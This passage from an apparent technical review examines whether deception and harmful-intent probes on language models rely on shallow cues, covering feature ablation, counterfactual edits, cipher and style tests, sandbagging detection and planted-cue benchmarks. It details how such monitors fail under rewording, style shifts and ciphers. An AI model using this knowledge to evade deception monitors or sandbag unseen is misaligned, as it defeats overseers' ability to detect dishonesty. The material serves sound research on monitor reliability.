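Kumar concludes that no single direction encodes deception. The table alone can't show this, because a linear probe always uses a single direction, and the unrestricted probes scored nearly 1. The table does show that the direction with the most variation is not the one that best separates the classes, which is unsurprising because texts vary in many other ways. Kumar's transfer tests are better evidence, because probes trained on one kind of deception did poorly on others, and choosing a better layer did not fix this.

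The style tests matter more for anyone who wants to know whether a probe relies on shallow cues. Kumar had the models write in eight styles, including pirate talk, Shakespearean English, slang and sarcasm. The average AUROC of the original probes fell to 0.759 on the 4B model and 0.485 on the 27B model. So probes that draw on several components can still depend on style. When Kumar added four of the styles to the training data, the probes scored 0.979 and 0.983 on the other four. The activations had contained a signal that survives a change of style, and the first probes had not learned to use it. (Restricting a probe to well-chosen components can also help it transfer, as *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reports.)

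It is less clear what that signal represents. A system prompt told the models to be honest or to deceive, so a probe that works in every style may be detecting that instruction. According to Paper Notes, 29% to 41% of the answers labelled deceptive in the main dataset might not be deceptive, because models sometimes answered correctly when told to lie.

### Removing a cue that goes with the label

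Erasing a suspected cue seems a cleaner test than counting rounds, but a shallow cue is only a problem when it correlates with the label, and that correlation makes it hard to remove the cue without also removing information about the label.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a classifier trained to detect a cue can also use features of the main task, even when the cue's own features would give it 100% accuracy. Using both can increase the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples, which training favors. INLP then removes a direction that mixes the cue with the task. In the earlier example, suppose the first activation represents the task, the second represents the cue, and (3, 4) is the classifier for the cue. A text at (1, 3) moves to (−0.8, 0.6), and a text at (1, −1) moves to (1.12, −0.84).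 Their first activations were equal before the removal and now have opposite signs. A task classifier that reads only the first activation was unaffected by the cue before the removal, but its output now depends on it.

To test this on real text, Kumar, Tan and Sharma trained classifiers to spot contradictions between two sentences, using only examples with the same value for the negation cue. The classifiers could not learn the cue from these examples, so removing it should not have affected them. But removing it with INLP reduced their accuracy to chance at every positive level of correlation between negation and contradiction. An experimenter who saw only this drop in accuracy would have wrongly concluded that the classifiers relied on negation.

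Stopping early does not solve the problem. In a synthetic task where sentence length was the cue, accuracy began to fall after several rounds of removal. By then, changing the length moved the classifier's output probability by about 25%, more than before any removal.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma recommend running any removal method on a clean classifier first. They also propose a score that needs no removal:

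*ψ* = |1 − *A*/*A*\*|,

where *A* is the classifier's accuracy on texts in which the cue points to the wrong label and *A*\* is a clean classifier's accuracy on the same texts. If the two are 60% and 80%, *ψ* is 0.25.

LEACE does not use a classifier to find its direction, but *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with it. Suppose deception raises one activation by 1 and length raises another by 1. In the data, 80% of long answers and 20% of short ones are deceptive. The average long answer differs from the average short one by (0.6, 1), where the 0.6 arises because long answers are more often deceptive. Removing that difference leaves only one quantity to read, the first activation minus 0.6 times the second.

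| Answer | Activations | Remaining score |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive and long | (1, 1) | 0.4 |
| Deceptive and short | (1, 0) | 1.0 |
| Honest and long | (0, 1) | −0.6 |
| Honest and short | (0, 0) | 0.0 |

Long and short answers now both average 0.2, so a check across the whole dataset shows no effect of length. But within both the deceptive and the honest answers, length still changes the score by 0.6. The gap between the two most common kinds of answer, deceptive and long versus honest and short, has shrunk from 1 to 0.4, so a deception probe would get worse even if it had never used length.

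He and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. When a cue and a label are associated, no method can hide the cue from linear classifiers both overall and within each class without destroying the linear signal for the label. They propose fitting the eraser within each class. In the example, long and short answers of the same class differ by (0, 1), so their eraser removes the second activation and leaves the first intact. They tested the method on image models. In chest X-rays, where a chest tube often accompanies a collapsed lung, ordinary LEACE left the tube detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The new version left it about as detectable but restored most of the diagnostic performance lost with ordinary LEACE.

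The algebra is the same for a language model's activations, so a removal test on a deception probe could run as follows:

1. Label every answer for the suspected cue as well as for deception, and check that all four combinations occur.
2. Fit the eraser within the honest answers and within the deceptive ones, using only training scenarios.
3. Score the frozen probe and a retrained one on new scenarios.
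4. Remove the same number of random directions for comparison, and repeat the real removal on a probe trained only on answers with the same value of the cue.
5. Within each class, check on new scenarios whether a linear classifier or a small neural network can still detect the cue.

Step 5 needs new data because, as He and colleagues note, a linear probe fitted to the eraser's own data will score exactly 0.5 by construction.

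A cheaper check compares directions without removing anything. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, trains one probe for the task and one for the shallow cue, and takes the absolute cosine of the angle between their weights:

|*w*₁·*w*₂| / (‖*w*₁‖ ‖*w*₂‖).

The overlap is 0 when the two directions are perpendicular and 1 when they lie on the same line. Singh fine-tuned small models to classify film reviews after planting cues in the reviews. In one version, negative reviews were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. With the cue in 99% of the training reviews, the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B on unmarked reviews was 49.0%, down from 93.2% without the cue, and the overlap in the deeper layers stayed high. In another version, each review began with a speaker's name that revealed the label. A probe could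 easily detect the name, but the overlap was close to zero. Singh concludes that a model can represent a cue without relying on it much.

The measure is less reliable than that suggests. The speaker's name still produced a gap of 30 percentage points between Llama's accuracy on marked and unmarked reviews. That is twice the gap from a third cue, word overlap between two sentences, for which the measure did rise. A high value of the measure is a reason to look further, but a low value does not rule out that a detector relies on the cue.

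### Removing features found by a sparse autoencoder

Directions found by INLP or LEACE have no names. The features of a sparse autoencoder may be easier to interpret. Added together, they approximate the activations:

*x* ≈ Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ,

where *d*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i* and *f*ᵢ is how strongly the feature is active in this text. To ablate a set of features, the experimenter subtracts their terms, *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ, from *x* and leaves everything else alone. A probe's score is approximately Σ *f*ᵢ(*w*·*d*ᵢ), so each feature's contribution is its activity times its alignment with the probe. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activity of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with 0.3 and 4 contributes 1.2. Ranking features by alignment alone would put them in the wrong order.

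In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found that the ranking of features also depends on how strongly the probe's training penalizes large weights. They trained logistic regression probes on the same activations with different penalties. Accuracy on the training data stayed between 0.98 and 1.00, but as the penalty grew, the number of top 30 features by weight shared with the unpenalized probe fell to 23, then 18, then 4. An ablation curve that follows such a ranking partly reflects the choice of penalty, so it makes sense to repeat the ranking with several penalties.

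The autoencoder's features also miss part of the activations. In Tiwari and colleagues' model, the autoencoder's reconstruction had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the original. Ablating features leaves the missing part in place, and a retrained probe can still find it. Scoring the probe on the reconstruction alone shows how much of the probe's evidence the features hold. Moustafa and colleagues found that probes on autoencoder features did about as well as probes on ordinary activations in Gemma-2-27B, or slightly worse.

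### What the probe reads and what drives the answer

A probe can be accurate by detecting something that has little effect on what the model does. Tiwari and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer deceptively, gave it factual statements, and recorded whether it replied "True" or "False". Their probe was a known truth direction with an AUROC of 0.98. They ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features by alignment with the probe, and again by how much a small change in each feature would shift the model's preference between the two replies. The top 100 features on each list shared only 12, though chance would give fewer than one.

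They then removed features and counted how many answers flipped. Removing 16 features near the top of both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing the same number of features from the probe's list alone flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still always replied "True" or "False", so it had not simply broken down. Removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's score by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features.

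The contrast between shared and probe-only features is weaker on new data. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half of the statements and tested on the other half, removing shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%. Part of the contrast also comes from ranking features only by their alignment with the probe. Removing sixteen features chosen for their actual contribution to the probe's score flipped 17.6%, close to the 18.1% flipped by removing the probe's whole direction. So the probe did use information that affects the answers, but its most aligned features were poor indicators of what that information was.

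A classifier can detect deception from a by-product instead of the cause, as long as the by-product reliably accompanies the behaviour. However, the by-product may disappear while the behaviour continues. A feature that drives the model's answer may also have nothing to do with deception. In one test, removing the shared features flipped 90 of 800 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and the share of correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. The features evidently supported the reply "True", and removing them did not make the model more honest.

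The number of features removed also mattered here. The flip rate rose to 31% with 96 shared features removed, then fell to 10% with all 126 removed, because the lowest-ranked features pushed the answer the other way. Someone who removed all 126 at once would have concluded that the features hardly affected the model.

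## Editing the cue out of the text

The experimenter changes one property of a text, scores both versions with the detector and compares the results. This requires only the detector's output, whereas removing directions or features requires access to the model's activations, which outsiders testing a commercial detector usually lack.

Some edits change the suspected cue and keep the meaning, such as rewording a harmful request. Others change the meaning and keep the cue, such as turning a harmful request into a harmless one with the same phrasing. If phrasing is the suspected cue, the two hypotheses predict different verdicts:

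| Text | If the detector uses only meaning | If the detector uses only phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, usual phrasing | Flags it | Flags it |
| Harmless, same phrasing | Passes it | Flags it |
| Harmful, new phrasing | Flags it | Passes it |
| Harmless, new phrasing | Passes it | Passes it |

When phrasing correlates with the label in a dataset, the test set consists mostly of texts from the first and last rows, where both detectors are right. The edits produce texts for the two middle rows.

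A real detector may use both meaning and phrasing, so the experimenter should record scores as well as verdicts. Suppose a detector adds 1 point for harmful meaning and 3 points for the usual phrasing, and flags anything above 2. Text with both scores 4, text with only the phrasing scores 3, text with only the harmful meaning scores 1, and text with neither scores 0. The verdicts are the same as those of a detector that ignores meaning, and only the scores show that meaning affects this detector's output.

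### Harmless requests phrased like harmful ones

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on probes that detect malicious prompts. They trained each probe on a collection of malicious requests, such as AdvBench or HarmBench, and a collection of ordinary ones, such as Alpaca or Dolly. The probes correctly classified more than 98% of held-out prompts from the same collections. Even probes on a model's first layer, which has hardly begun to combine the words, were 94% to 98% accurate in one comparison.

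The researchers then trained naive Bayes classifiers, which add up the evidence from each word or short sequence of words (an n-gram) as if each were independent of the others. Their accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%, so the datasets contain strong surface cues.

As with other baselines, that doesn't show that the probes use the same cues. Here, even agreement on individual prompts would prove little. If a probe is right on 99% of prompts and the n-gram classifier on 95%, both are right on at least 94%, however they work. A word like "bomb" is also part of what makes a request harmful, so a detector that understood every prompt would do well on the same examples.

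For a more direct test, Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these rewrites as harmless. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewrites, most of the errors disappeared. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless collection.

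| Model | Malicious collection | Original prompts | Harmless rewrites, same phrasing | Harmless rewrites, new phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 98.6 | 24.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 99.3 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 99.5 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

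The content is harmless in the last two columns, so the change in verdict between them must come from the wording. This is good evidence that the probes depend heavily on wording.

It is easy to get the expected result of such a test backwards. At one point, Wang and colleagues predict that a probe with real understanding would do much worse on the rewrites. That would follow only if "malicious" were still the correct label, and their discussion of the paraphrases makes clear that it isn't. Writing out a table of predictions beforehand helps avoid this mistake.

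The experiment also leaves out one of the four kinds of text, harmful requests in new phrasing, so the recovery could mean that the probes label anything unfamiliar as harmless. The paraphrases may also resemble Alpaca, since a language model wrote most of Alpaca's instructions too. The closest evidence on the missing case comes from probes that Wang and colleagues trained on other malicious collections, which detected between 0% and 43% of the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench. The probes therefore seem to miss harm in unfamiliar phrasing, although those collections also differ in topic.

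These verdicts also don't show that the probes ignore meaning. A probe could score every harmless rewrite below its original and still flag both, like the detector with scores of 4 and 3. The AUROC for originals against rewrites would show whether that happened.

Wang and colleagues also asked the language models directly whether prompts were safe. Because the models were right on 96.5% to 100% of prompts in four collections, the researchers conclude that the models understand harmfulness but the probes don't use that understanding. This may be right, but the models were asked only about the original prompts, where counting words also works well. Asking them about the harmless rewrites would have been a better test.

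### Deleting or disguising the keywords

*The Illusion of Intent*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, tests probes for malicious intent by removing the most predictive words from the text. Across several language models, the probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. The paper presents this as evidence that the probes rely on surface features rather than on reasoning about meaning.

An AUROC below 0.10 is a reversed ranking. Probes that had simply lost their evidence would have scored about 0.5.

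Deleting attack keywords can make a probe score malicious prompts below benign ones. The remaining words may have negative weights. Suppose a probe adds 5 points for an attack keyword and subtracts 2 for technical wording. A malicious prompt with both scores 3, and a benign prompt with neither scores 0. Deleting the keyword lowers the malicious prompt's score to −2. The deletion could also lower scores by damaging the text. Malicious prompts contain more of the keywords, so they lose more words, and the probe may give lower scores to short or broken text. Deleting the same number of words from the benign prompts would test this second explanation.

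Deleting keywords can also make a harmful prompt harmless. Without its last word, "How to make a bomb" is no longer a harmful request, so even a perfect detector should stop flagging it. It would score the edited prompt about the same as other harmless text, so this effect explains a fall toward 0.5 but not the reversal. The paper's other test avoids this problem by using benign and malicious prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent, and it exposed further weaknesses in standard probes.

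*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) applied probes to models that had learned to communicate in character-level ciphers, which disguise the words. Probes trained on the original models still reached an AUROC of up to 0.9885. The paper interprets this as a safety signal that survives changes to the surface of the text.

The probes therefore did not depend on the literal spelling. They could still depend on keywords, because a model that has learned a cipher may produce much the same activations for a dangerous word in cipher as for the plain word. In the same paper, probes that monitor text as it arrives often flag harmless questions from biologists because of their terminology. Both results would make sense if the probes track dangerous vocabulary, whether in plain text or in cipher.

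### Finding and testing cues automatically

These tests began with a suspicion about what the cue was. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe a system that generates the suspicions as well. It is unrelated to the 2004 unmasking method and works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
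2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches its description, and the system merges near-duplicates.
3. The system runs each pattern on 5,000 labelled examples. It keeps patterns that are clearly associated with a label, provided that the association holds up on a separate part of the data.
4. It looks at examples where the pattern is present but the associated label is wrong, and checks whether the classifier predicts that label unusually often.
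5. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern and keep the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, Qwen3-32B checks the label, and GPT-4o tries again if an edit fails.
6. The system compares the classifier's output before and after each edit:

Δ*p* = *p*(associated label | edited text) − *p*(associated label | original text).

The system counts a cue as exploited if Δ*p* averages below −3 percentage points and a paired *t*-test is significant at the 1% level. For example, if the probability of "contradiction" falls from 0.90 to 0.78 in one pair and from 0.60 to 0.56 in another, the average Δ*p* is −8 points.

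Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on MultiNLI, the sentence-pair dataset discussed above. The system generated 625 candidate patterns, kept ten, and confirmed nine of those for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Five of the ten appear below. The odds ratio is the odds of the associated label when the pattern is present, divided by the odds when it is absent.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average Δ*p* | Confirmed for |
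|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

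The pattern with the strongest association in the data failed the test for both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this to show that a high odds ratio does not guarantee that a model exploits a cue. That is true in general, but this case supports it only weakly. The average shift was almost the same as for negation words, but the test used only 27 pairs instead of 421. The researchers calculate that it had just a 34% chance of detecting an effect of this size, so the result leaves open whether the models exploit the pattern. About 80 pairs would have raised that chance to 80% at the usual 5% significance level.

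The editing model can also make mistakes. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept the correct label. On MultiNLI, 45 of 50 did, and the failures included softening "never" to "rarely". Those five were borderline, but if a tenth of the edits really changed the label, a perfect classifier's probability for the old label could fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0 on those edits. The average Δ*p* would then be about −10 points even if the classifier did not rely on the cue at all. Four of the nine cues confirmed for BERT had smaller shifts than that.

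Comparing two classifiers on the same edits helps rule out the possibility that the edits often changed the correct label. For the pattern with "there" or "was" in the premise, BERT's probability fell, while RoBERTa's barely moved on average. If the edits had often changed the correct label, RoBERTa's probability should have fallen too. The comparison therefore gives stronger evidence that BERT relies on the cue than the size of its drop alone.

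### When the cue is part of the meaning

As a check, Ravuru and Srivastava ran the system on two datasets of film reviews. It confirmed none of the five testable cues in one and none of the eight in the other, with average shifts of −0.3 and −0.7 points. The researchers had expected this because the cues were words such as "terrible" and "excellent", which express the sentiment that the classifier is supposed to detect.

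The classifier may still use those words despite this result, although one passage of the paper describes them as correlations that models have learned to ignore. The edits had to preserve each review's sentiment, so the edited text still contained other evidence of it. A classifier that relied entirely on sentiment words could pass this test if it recognized the replacements. Copies of a cue cause the same problem in ablation when they keep the curve flat.

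On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the system confirmed all ten cues for both models. Several were mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation, which a toxicity detector shouldn't treat as toxic in themselves. But the largest shift, −66.8 points for BERT, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults help make a comment toxic, just as "terrible" helps make a review negative.

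The individual shifts also overlap. When a comment contained several of the suspected cues, GPT-4o removed them together, and the whole change was attributed to each one. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat Δ*p* as an upper limit on what one cue contributes. When they removed cues one at a time, all of the ten except interjections still passed for BERT.

### Honest answers that resemble lies

For a deception detector, a useful edit keeps the false statement and removes the attempt to mislead. *Position* runs tests of this kind on two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes, one trained on contrasting instructions and the other on role-played lies. These tests produced the false alarms mentioned earlier. Every test response counts as honest because the model is openly joking, playing a part or passing on someone else's words.

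| Task | Responses flagged as deceptive |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, a "wrong answers only" game, or reciting an actor's line | 87% to 100% |
| Speaking as an alien, paraphrasing a lie, or translating one | Under 36% |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 4% (instruction probe), 96% (role-play probe) |

*Position* concludes that these probes respond to role-play, false statements or deception as a topic, and not to intent. The high rates support this because in tasks such as the recital, the model is told exactly which line to speak and isn't trying to fool anyone.

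The low rates are harder to interpret. In the published example of the alien task, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country, so there is no falsehood to detect. In the paraphrasing example, the model surrounds the lie with honest comments on its own paraphrase, while the recited line stands alone. The experiment averages the probe's scores over the whole response, so these comments could have lowered the paraphrasing score. This may partly explain the gap between reciting and paraphrasing, so the gap does not show that the probes detected that paraphrasing is harmless.

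Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about probes trained on contrasting instructions. They also report false alarms on responses that aren't deceptive, but find that the choice of instructions largely determines how well a probe works. They infer that the instructions capture deceptive intent rather than particular content. The two findings are compatible if a probe trained on orders to deceive learns to recognize any order to say something false, including one in the rules of a game.

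An experimenter can also edit a text's format. In a test on Llama 3.2 3B, a probe trained on role-played lies had an AUROC of only 0.221 on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a task). The role-played lies were free dialogue, while the sandbagging responses had a rigid multiple-choice format. To see whether format explained the reversed ranking, the experimenter replaced all 912 responses with a fixed sentence in which only the chosen answer varied.

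| Activations used by the probe | Original responses | Fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Average over the last four tokens (words or word fragments) | 0.577 | 0.385 |

The edit raised the score on the first probe, so someone who had tried only that probe might have blamed the original format for much of the reversal. But the same edit lowered the score on the second probe, which alone might have led them to conclude that the format helped.

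The fixed sentence also removed the reasoning on which each response's label was based, so the test no longer contained visible sandbagging. It left the questions unchanged, so any cue in the prompt remained. Most of the deceptive responses came from different question sets than the honest ones, and a score based only on the source of the question reached an AUROC of 0.946.

### Edits that change more than one thing

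Nobody can change one property of a text and hold all the others fixed, and a language model often changes more than the experimenter asked for. Wang and colleagues even required an extra change by telling GPT-4o to choose harmless words that looked or sounded like the harmful ones, such as "book" for "bomb" and "lauder clothes" for "launder money". Some of the resulting prompts are probably nonsense, and a probe's output on nonsense may have little to do with phrasing or harm. Making similar swaps in ordinary prompts would show how often the probes flag a text just because it is odd.

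In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) propose a more general remedy, which is to rewrite each text twice. They developed it for reward models, which score a language model's responses during training, but it works for any system that outputs a score. They noticed that when GPT-4o changes a text's sentiment, it nearly always corrects the typos too, so comparing the original with the rewrite mixes the effect of sentiment with the effect of typos. If GPT-4o rewrites its own text again to restore the original sentiment, the experimenter can compare the two rewrites, which are both free of typos.

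For a text *y* that has the property in question, the estimated effect is

*δ* = *R*(Re(Re(*y*, 0), 1)) − *R*(Re(*y*, 0)),

where *R* is the score, Re(*y*, 0) is the text rewritten without the property, and Re(…, 1) puts the property back. For a text that starts without it, the order is reversed. Averaging *δ* over many texts gives the estimate.

Suppose a deception detector adds 1 point for hedging and 2 for typos:

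| Version | Hedges | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| First rewrite | No | No | 0 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | No | 1 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of 3, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of 1. The original and the second rewrite both contain hedges, so the gap between their scores measures the effect of the unwanted changes. Reber and colleagues found such a gap when they rewrote responses twice for sentiment and scored them with a reward model.

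They prove that the method is unbiased under two conditions. The unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of everything else. The first condition can easily fail, because removing hedges may shorten the text and adding them may lengthen it, and the difference in length then does not cancel. The second fails if, for example, the detector reacts to hedges only in text with typos. Scores are better measured before conversion to probabilities, because probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly move and effects on them don't simply add.

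Another approach is to measure the unwanted changes. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) built detectors of AI-written text from SAE features, each with a short description in plain English. For each active feature, they gave the description to a Gemini model and asked it to paraphrase the document without that feature. They then compared the change in the detector's score with the change predicted from the feature's contribution.

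The predictions were most accurate on academic peer reviews. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.69 to 0.81, and the predicted direction was right for 89% to 99% of features. On a more varied collection of texts, the correlation was 0.36 to 0.62 and the predicted direction was right for 60% to 81%.

The features also show what else each paraphrase changed, which an experimenter who sees only the text and the final score would miss. In the cleanest case, the targeted feature shifted by 0.63 on a normalized scale and the other features by 0.07 on average. In the worst case, the figures were 0.25 and 0.22, so the paraphrase changed the other features almost as much as the one it was meant to remove. Even a small average shift can matter, because a detector may use many other features.

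In a broader test, Dugan and colleagues asked a model to edit AI-written documents to sound more human. A general request changed the detector's verdict on at most 8.7% of them. When the model received the list of active features and revised each document three times, 60% to 100% of the verdicts changed. The researchers take this as a sign, though not proof, that the lists covered most of what the detectors used.

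Some of those features are very superficial. One responds to double colons after bold section headings, which appear in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and 11 by people. Earlier researchers recommended removing formatting features from such detectors, but Dugan and colleagues argue that a quirk found consistently in AI-written text may be legitimate evidence. Their argument is reasonable for a detector of AI-written text, since style is part of what it is meant to recognize. It would be weak for a deception detector, because a model can change its formatting and still lie.

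## Trying the test where the shallow cue is known

An ablation curve can have the same shape for several reasons. Nobody knows whether a real deception detector relies on a few shallow cues, so nobody can check the test's result. Experimenters can find out how often the test is wrong by running it on detectors whose cue they planted, and then on data without the cue.

### Planting a cue

1. Choose a marker that has nothing to do with the label, such as a stock closing phrase, and check that it doesn't already predict the label in the data.
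2. Insert it into a chosen share of the deceptive training texts, say 40%. Give all the other texts a varied neutral phrase of the same length, so that length doesn't become a second cue.
3. Train the detector in the usual way.
4. Add the marker to new honest texts and see whether their scores rise. If they don't, the detector never learned the cue, and the ablation test has nothing to find.
5. Have someone who doesn't know the marker run the ablation test. Record how early the marker comes up for removal and how far the curve falls compared with random removal.
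6. Repeat with smaller shares until the test misses the marker.
7. Repeat with the marker in the same share of both classes, where it carries no information. If the test still reports that the detector depends on it, that is a false alarm.

Step 7 needs many runs. Even if 20 runs produce no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

The shares of deceptive and honest texts that contain the marker determine how strong the cue is. If these shares are *a* and *b*, a detector that uses only the marker has an AUROC of 0.5 + (*a* − *b*)/2. The AUROC is 0.70 when the shares are 40% and 0%, and 0.55 when they are 10% and 0%. Planting several phrases that always occur together would show whether the test still works when a cue has copies.

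Reliance on a rare cue is harder to detect. If the marker occurs in 1% of the test texts, removing it can change at most 1% of the classifications, so an accuracy curve will hardly change even if the detector relies on the marker whenever it appears. The experimenter has to score texts that contain the marker separately.

### Actors' names in film reviews

This is a realistic worry, because a model can learn a cue from very few examples. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names in short extracts from film reviews and trained GPT-2, an early language model, to label each extract positive or negative. One actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. The planted names were in 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews, or about 72. The researchers then replaced the actor's name in new reviews with one of the two planted names.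 The table shows the percentage the model labelled correctly.

| Reviews | "Positive" actor | Original actor | "Negative" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8 | 84.1 | 54.3 |
| Negative | 33.4 | 69.9 | 87.4 |

When the name pointed to the wrong label, accuracy fell by 33.1 points on average. It fell by 10.9 points when 0.1% of the training reviews contained names, and by 71.6 points when 1% did, which left almost no reviews correctly classified.

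Eshuijs and colleagues also varied how often the name matched the label. Their chart shows accuracy falling by 33.1 points when the name always matched, 19.2 when it matched 90% of the time and 9.6 at 80%, though their text gives 4 for the last figure. At 50%, where the name was uninformative, accuracy changed by 0.1 points, which is the result step 7 should give.

Because the researchers knew the cue, they could trace how the model used it. They ran the model on a review containing the planted name, then on the same review with a neutral name of the same length and gender. They copied activations from the second run into the first, one component at a time, and measured how much the output changed. Three attention heads in the last layers, especially one of them, had the largest direct effect. Attention heads carry information from one word's position to another's. Earlier layers, especially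 the first, added associated information to the name, and the late heads used that information to push the output toward a label.

To check this account, the researchers copied only these parts of the planted name's activity into a run with a neutral name. This reproduced 57% of the accuracy lost on positive reviews and 69% of the accuracy gained on negative ones. The rest of the effect must come through other pathways.

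Switching the heads off reduced the accuracy lost to misleading names from 30 points to 6. On reviews with their original actors, it lowered accuracy by 0.3 points for positive reviews and raised it by 0.6 for negative ones. An ablation curve measured on ordinary reviews would have been nearly flat, even though the heads caused most of the shortcut's effect.

Planted names can also test the ranking that an ablation loop depends on. Eshuijs and colleagues compared how well three methods of scoring each word's importance separated planted names from neutral ones. Their own method reads the scores off the attention heads. LIME alters the input thousands of times and fits a simple model to the results. Both did better than integrated gradients. The experiment covered only one kind of cue in one small model, and they warn that their method may point to the wrong word when a model gathers the meaning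 of a whole sentence at the final full stop.

### Planting a cue in the numbers

A real dataset may always contain further cues that nobody planted. Synthetic data avoid this. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) generate numbers that stand in for activations. Each example has a label of +1 or −1 and three kinds of measurement:

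- a core number, equal to the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1
- a cue, built in the same way but five times as large, whose sign matches the label in 90% of the training examples and half of the test examples
- up to a few thousand measurements of pure noise

The core number alone separates the classes almost perfectly, so a probe does not need the cue. An ordinary probe still relies on the cue heavily, because training favours small weights. A measurement five times as large needs only a fifth of the weight to have the same effect on the score, and since the usual penalty grows with the square of the weight, the penalty is a twenty-fifth as large. Given enough noise measurements, the probe sorts most examples by the cue and uses the noise to memorise the 10% that are exceptions. It then scores perfectly on its training data but fails when the cue stops matching the label.

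An experimenter can vary the cue's size and how closely it matches the label one at a time, and see which affects the result of the ablation test. But real activations are less tidy, so a test that works here may still fail on a language model.

### Birds and hair colour

Researchers who don't want to plant their own cue can use public benchmarks with a known one. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the best known, Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. The task is to tell the two kinds of bird apart, and the background is the cue. *SAGE* (2026) gives the size of each group:

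| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |

The test set has as many birds of each kind on water as on land. Sagawa and colleagues compute accuracy for each of the four groups, then report average accuracy, which weights the groups by their share of the training data, and worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest of the four. A classifier that used only the background would have an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

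They trained the same kind of network in three ways. None of the three used any information about the groups.

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Stopped after one pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% |

The averages differ by 3.5 points and the worst groups by more than 53. With standard settings, the network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so it had apparently memorised many of the exceptions. The three networks would make a good trial for an ablation test, which should show that the last depends most on the background.

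In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognize blond hair and the cue is gender. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men. A classifier that misclassified all of those and no others would have an average accuracy of 99.1%. But gender predicts the answer less well than the background does in Waterbirds, because only 24% of the images of women show blond hair, compared with 2% of the images of men. A classifier that relied on gender alone would do badly even on average, so an ablation test should show that the classifier uses gender together with real evidence about hair.

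*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary training with 11 methods for making classifiers less dependent on a known cue. Its October 2026 results, given in percent, also cover the CivilComments dataset.

| Benchmark | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Best method, worst group |
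|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 | 62.6 | 90.9 |
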